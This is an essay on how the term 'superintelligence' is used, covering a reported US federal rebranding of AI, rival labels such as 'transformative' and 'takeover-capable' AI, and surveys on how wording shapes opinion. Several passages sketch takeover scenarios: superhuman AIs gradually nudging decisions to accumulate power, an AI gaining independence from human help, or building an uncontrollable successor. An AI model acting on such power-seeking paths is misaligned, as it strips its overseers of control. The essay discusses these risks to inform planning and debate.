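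Representatives of the AI companies would not discuss the change on the record, but some told Lawler privately that their companies broadly supported the new name and would use "SI" with the president and the federal government. Others didn't expect it to spread beyond those settings. One compared the new name to Trump's "Gulf of America", which many oil executives adopted. In a YouGov poll that week, 53 per cent thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9 per cent preferred "super intelligence".

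On 8 October, Salon reported that technology leaders were praising the new name while Trump was calling critics "the enemy".

### Why rename it?

Trump's stated reason has some merit. "Artificial" can mean "made by people", as in artificial light, or "imitation", as in artificial flowers. The computer scientist John McCarthy used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop, and people have argued ever since about which meaning applies. According to Stanciuc, the White House objects that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. Dropping "artificial" would address that objection, but the objection doesn't justify using "super" instead, which claims an ability the film recommender doesn't have.

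Critics suspect other motives. Lawler thinks Trump and the industry want to escape a public backlash against AI, and especially against data centres, which use huge amounts of electricity. TechRadar's *Trump wants to rename Artificial Intelligence ‘Super Intelligence’* argues that his real message was that he doesn't want to regulate the technology. These explanations are compatible, since Trump could want a more flattering name for AI because he admires it, because he thinks it is unpopular and because he wants to protect it from regulation.

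The new name is an odd way to calm people down. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, points out that it was already a technical term, which many of its users took to mean the most dangerous thing the industry could build. That same week, Sanders asked whether anyone really wanted "a super intelligence" that could escape human control.

### One word for everything

The old meaning gave people a short way to separate today's products from AI far beyond human ability, but federal writing no longer has it. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* offers schoolchildren "SI literacy", meaning lessons about AI they can already use. It presents a July 2025 order on exporting American AI technology as "The American SI Stack". Someone who searched for "super intelligence" to find out what the government thinks about machines much cleverer than people would first have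 to read through material about current products.

Capital letters and a space are not enough to distinguish the "super intelligence" Trump wants to promote from the "artificial superintelligence" Sanders wants to ban. Listeners can't hear them, and reporters have already dropped them. Roll Call printed Trump's remarks at the UN with "superintelligence" as one word, and the Associated Press printed Sanders's with it as two, so each man appears to be using the other's term. The main remaining difference is the word "artificial", which Trump set out to remove.

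The change also makes it easier to switch between the two meanings mid-sentence. The government declares on its website that America is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win it. Under the statute's definition, everyone in the race achieved super intelligence years ago, since banks had software to spot fraud in the 1990s. The slogan is exciting only if the reader imagines something nobody has built yet. Trump's claim that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" has the same weakness. Someone who accepts it because a machine far smarter than people might decide wars could end up supporting faster permits for data centres that mostly serve ordinary chatbots.

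Lawyers will probably manage better than anyone else, because a court goes by a statute's definition, whatever name the statute gives the technology. Even they will have extra work. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, calls the order a "terminology challenge" for people who run companies' AI compliance, and Wiley Rein warns that federal wording may diverge from state laws and international standards, which still say "AI".

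The bigger risk is in public debate, where hardly anyone defines the word. If a pollster asks Americans whether the government should ban superintelligence, some will think of a machine that could outwit all of humanity and others of the program that summarises their email. The pollster would combine their answers into one percentage, which both Sanders and Trump could quote.

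## Describing very capable AI without one fixed label

People who discuss very capable AI can describe the particular system they mean instead of calling it superintelligence. A pollster, for example, could ask about a program that codes better than most programmers but loses track of long projects, a system that outperforms every living expert, or one that could defeat all of humanity in a conflict. Governments and companies would have to prepare for these very differently, and one word is unlikely to describe all of them well.

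Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "superintelligence", but for less capable AI they usually avoid the labels "AGI" and "human-level intelligence". The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that each of these labels could reasonably mean several things, so the two writers spell out the idea when they need it.

### A name that nobody will borrow

Short, impressive words lose their precise meaning because so many people want to use them, as when the US government extended "super intelligence" to all AI. One writer on AI risk concluded that defending such a word is mostly wasted effort, and that people with a specific idea to protect should give it a name too clumsy for casual conversation. The writer chose "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI so far beyond humanity that it could out-plan everyone. The writer thinks even a slight mismatch between such an AI's goals and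 people's goals would have extreme results.

This leaves plain "superintelligence" free for weaker systems, which the writer also worries about. A company might run huge numbers of moderately superhuman AIs, none of them dangerous alone. They could remain very useful while nudging decisions in ways that gave them more and more power. That risk is hard to discuss without a word for those AIs.

The phrase "overwhelming superintelligence" is probably clumsy enough to keep advertisers from using it. But writers also tire of long names, and many will drop "overwhelming" within a few pages, leaving readers with "superintelligence" again.

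Other people in the same discussion thought the word "superintelligence" was worth defending. Bostrom had used it for something far beyond people in nearly every field, and they could not remember anyone using it, until recently, for AI that beats most people at a few tasks, a standard that a pocket calculator would meet. They also argued that if careful writers give up a word whenever marketers misuse it, marketers can do the same to its replacement.

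They are right about the history, but listeners today may understand the word differently. One participant agreed about the history but still wanted a separate term, because marketers were gradually taking over the old one. Strictly speaking, "super" can describe something only a little better than a person, though it may bring to mind Superman, who is far stronger than any weightlifter. Researchers who have all read Bostrom can keep using his word among themselves, but a senator or a journalist can't assume that the audience has read him.

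Another participant pointed out that people wanted new terms for two separate reasons. One was to make finer distinctions, which would be worthwhile even if nobody had ever misused "superintelligence". The other was to keep ahead of the hype, which is an endless task.

"Overwhelming" also has a problem, because whether it fits an AI depends partly on the world's defences. An AI only a little cleverer than people might overwhelm a country with poor computer security, while a much cleverer one might fail against a country that had prepared.

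The writer who proposed the term saw this as an advantage, because people can avoid being overwhelmed either by not building AI above a certain level or by strengthening their defences, and the term covers both. The critic answered that anyone planning for the risk has to know which problem they face. Above some level of ability, controlling an AI may be hopeless. An AI well below that level could still pose a serious risk of takeover, but people might have a decent chance of controlling it. Such an AI could also build an uncontrollable successor, in which case the urgent job is to stop it from doing so.

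The critic's distinction is more useful for planning, just as flood engineers need to measure the water level and the height of the wall separately. The writer's term works better as a warning, because residents mostly want to know whether their homes will flood.

### What the other names describe

"Transformative AI" describes AI by its effects. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace the term to Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 2016 he defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often quantify this change, for example as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth. An increase from 3 to 30 per cent a year would cut the time an economy takes to double in size from about 23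 years to less than three.

Economic statistics can show whether this has happened, but only afterwards, possibly long afterwards. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when an AI with some ability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes society. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity across the sector took two to four decades to respond. AI may spread much faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Even so, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

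Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" conveys great ability and great numbers without needing a definition. But listeners fill in the other details themselves, and a real country of geniuses would have rivalries, consciences and a need for sleep. The phrase also stops at the level of human genius, so it doesn't convey well that the ceiling may be much higher. This matters less to Amodei than it would to others, because he expects diminishing returns beyond that level.

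Dario Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" describes "powerful AI" by listing its abilities. Such an AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei sums up the list as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". With a list like this, people can check a system item by item and say which abilities it still lacks.

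The name "powerful AI" doesn't help someone who hasn't seen the list, though. Lockwood, whose online notes collect predictions about superintelligence, quotes Amodei as saying in 2026 that powerful AI would be able to do "most or all jobs, not just entry level". Someone who knew only that remark would probably imagine something much less able than a Nobel Prize winner, since most jobs don't require that much ability.

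"Takeover-capable AI" names the ability that worries people most. Its supporters like it because it doesn't imply that an AI must be in a different class of intelligence to be dangerous. Individual people have taken over countries while being cleverer than their rivals in only a few ways, often by persuading others, one after another, that they would be better off obeying. Like "overwhelming", the term depends on the world's defences, but a speaker can specify them, as in "could take over the world against the defences of 2026".

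A related proposal is to ask whether an AI could gain independence, meaning it could keep itself running and get what it needed without human help. This too depends on its surroundings. An AI with access to today's internet could do paid work and order computer parts by post, but one limited to the technology of the 1800s might have to mine coal and build a steam engine to drive a mechanical computer.

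Each of these descriptions covers some system that another leaves out.

| Description | A system it includes | Another description that leaves the system out |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | A cheap AI no cleverer than an ordinary office worker, which nearly every company uses and which makes the economy grow ten times as fast | Powerful AI, because the system is far below a Nobel Prize winner |
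| A country of geniuses | A million brilliant mathematicians that can do nothing except write proofs | Takeover-capable AI, because proofs alone won't take over anything |
| Powerful AI | A system with every ability on Amodei's list, which its developer keeps secret and hardly uses | Transformative AI, because nothing has changed yet |
| Takeover-capable AI | A superb hacker, liar and organiser that is hopeless at most sciences | Powerful AI, because it would need to excel in most fields |

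### Saying it in plain words

Someone who only wants to say that AI has a high ceiling can do so in twenty words without any of these names: "AI could become much better than the best people at nearly all mental work, and nobody knows how much better."

To make a more specific claim, a speaker should say which people the AI would beat, by how much, and across what range of work. She should also say how fast it would think and how many copies could run, because a million fast copies of an expert can do far more than one. A few example tasks help, since most people find a task easier to picture than a level of ability. The speaker should also state how unsure she is about the upper limit of AI ability.

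A single score can't replace a description of what an AI system can and can't do. Sarma and colleagues discuss a scheme that divides human thinking into ten areas, such as reasoning and memory, and tests AI on each. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent overall and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. A hospital considering either model would learn more from being told that such systems had severe problems with long-term memory than from the overall score.

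Take the sentence "Superintelligence could transform drug research." Three people might all say it and mean the following:

- "AI could do the desk work of drug research about as well as an experienced researcher, including reading papers, planning experiments and analysing results. It would be ten times as fast, and a company could run a thousand copies. People would still do the laboratory work. I'm almost certain this is possible."
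- "AI could be clearly better than the best living expert in every science that drug research uses. With a million copies, each 50 times as fast as a person, it could do ten years of a research field's thinking in under three months. Trials in patients would still take years. I think this is probably possible."
- "AI could be so far ahead that all the world's drug researchers, working together for a century, couldn't match what it designed in a month. It might predict a drug's effects on a patient well enough to make most trials unnecessary. I don't know whether anything could be that good or, if it could, how much better still an AI might get."

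The first speaker means something a drug company should plan for when it decides how many researchers to hire, while the third means something that might make much of a medicines regulator's work obsolete. Because all three said "superintelligence", they could have agreed with one another without noticing that they meant different things.

The rewritten versions still contain vague words, such as "clearly" and "probably". The uncertainty about the ceiling is the easiest to make more exact. Suppose a fourth speaker thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that AI could reach at least the first level, a 70 per cent chance for at least the second, and a 20 per cent chance for at least the third. These probabilities can't rise from one level to the next, because an AI at a higher level could also do everything at the lower ones. By subtraction, she gives a 5 per cent chance that the ceiling is below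 the first level, 25 per cent that it is between the first and second, 50 per cent that it is between the second and third, and 20 per cent that it is at the third or higher.

Those are chances that such an AI is possible at all, so she should give any date separately.

### Whether the words change people's answers

Choosing terms carefully is useful only if people react differently to different terms. Researchers can test this by asking randomly chosen groups the same question, with a different term for each group.

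Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two experiments, with mostly British participants, on whether the term used for a technology changes how people see it. In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "computer program" or "sophisticated statistical model", and rated what it described. The term accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in how familiar the technology seemed and 18 per cent of the variation in how competent it seemed. But the term made no significant difference to whether people thought the technology would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness.

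In the second experiment, 622 participants read about a worker whose tasks or performance rating came from either a human manager or a system given one of six names. They trusted the system more, and thought it fairer, when it was called an "algorithm" than when it was called "artificial intelligence".

Langer and colleagues suggest that the explicit comparison with humans may explain why the term made no difference to the task ratings. People making that comparison may think of the thing only as "not a human", whatever it is called. If so, naming the people an AI has to outperform may also reduce the effect of the label. That would favour plain description, though nobody has tested it directly.

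Other experiments found that the choice of term had little effect. *General attitudes toward AI*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes a survey that asked Americans whether a technology needed careful management. Some read about "AI", some about "robots" and some about both. GovAI's *Appendix C* reports that the term used did not change the answers. This may be because the question was easy to agree with.

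Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages about AI, written either with or without human-like wording. The human-like version said that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". On 12 of 13 measures, the results favoured the view that the wording made no difference.

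A further 97 of the 815 participants read articles that warned of catastrophe, and their opinions did change. They thought worse of AI's effect on society, and the data were about 147,000 times as likely if that opinion had shifted as if it had not. They also became less confident in safety testing. The articles' content evidently mattered much more than their style. Hou and colleagues add that one sitting can't show what years of reading similar language might do.

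None of these experiments tested the word "superintelligence". Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, expects "super" to worry people more than "artificial" does, according to eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026).

Public surveys suggest that the word "superintelligence" alone conveys little about how far beyond humans such AI would be. The Sentience Institute, a non-profit research group, asked American adults when three kinds of AI would exist, without defining any of them. Its *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports median answers of two years for artificial general intelligence, five for human-level AI and five for artificial superintelligence. Respondents' median date for superintelligence was therefore the same as for human-level AI, even though the two should be far apart, and only general intelligence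 got a different date, despite meaning much the same as human-level AI.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on such systems, asked 2,000 American adults about "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 49 per cent expected expert-level AI within two years and 49 per cent expected superhuman AI within five. These respondents did put a gap between the two levels, but the surveys differed in too many other ways to show that clearer wording was the reason.

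Experts react to wording too. In a survey described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI researchers' forecast for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than their forecast for machines that do every task better than humans. Before giving a date for full automation, 774 researchers had to say when AI would replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Thinking about a surgeon may have made them more cautious. Researchers in an earlier survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also put full automation much later.

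The wording of a survey question also affects how fast experts seem to be changing their minds. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines that do every task better than humans moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five high-quality American surveys about AI and found more negative views than positive ones in all five. The percentages depended a lot on the question. In one survey that offered a middle answer, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. In another, 55 per cent expected more harm than good and 34 per cent expected more good.

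### What people lose without a label

The three rewritten claims about drug research are each more than 45 words long, which is too long to repeat in every paragraph. A writer can describe a system once and give it a short name for the rest of the article. If the article is widely read, other people may start using the name without the description.

Readers may also fail to find an article that avoids the usual word, because people search for terms they already know. Charles (2026), in *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum*, reported that two months after Trump's order, people in every US state still searched for "artificial intelligence" more than "super intelligence". An essayist is unlikely to change search habits that a president couldn't change quickly. The simplest solution is to put "superintelligence" in the title and define it in the first paragraph.

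A shared name also helps people to organise. The founders of AI research chose "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s partly because it was abstract enough to unite mathematicians, psychologists and engineers. Many scientists disliked it, but in 1969 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, thought it might be "easier to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it". The phrase was still in use in September 2026. Campaigners against superintelligence would likewise find it hard to replace that word on a placard with a description of whom an AI outperforms and by how much.

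Forecasting platforms need stricter definitions because they have to decide who was right, so Metaculus gives its questions about AGI concrete tests. Sarma and colleagues think such tests probably make the forecasts earlier, since narrow criteria are easier to meet than broad ones. The Metaculus median was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. People usually quote the date without mentioning the tests, which are less demanding than many definitions of AGI.

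In exercises run in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on what they meant by AGI and how much time they thought they had. A group that must decide in one afternoon needs to agree on a definition first, even an imperfect one.

Laws also need agreed thresholds, but these can be set without a label such as "superintelligence". Most countries let people vote at 18 without deciding exactly when a child becomes an adult. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already have policies that call for stronger safety measures when a model gains a specific dangerous ability, whether or not anyone would call it generally intelligent. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their plans if AI can complete weeks-long software projects by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. A legislator could likewise require security checks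 once a model can break into a well-defended network, and an outside review once it can do a month of AI research unaided.
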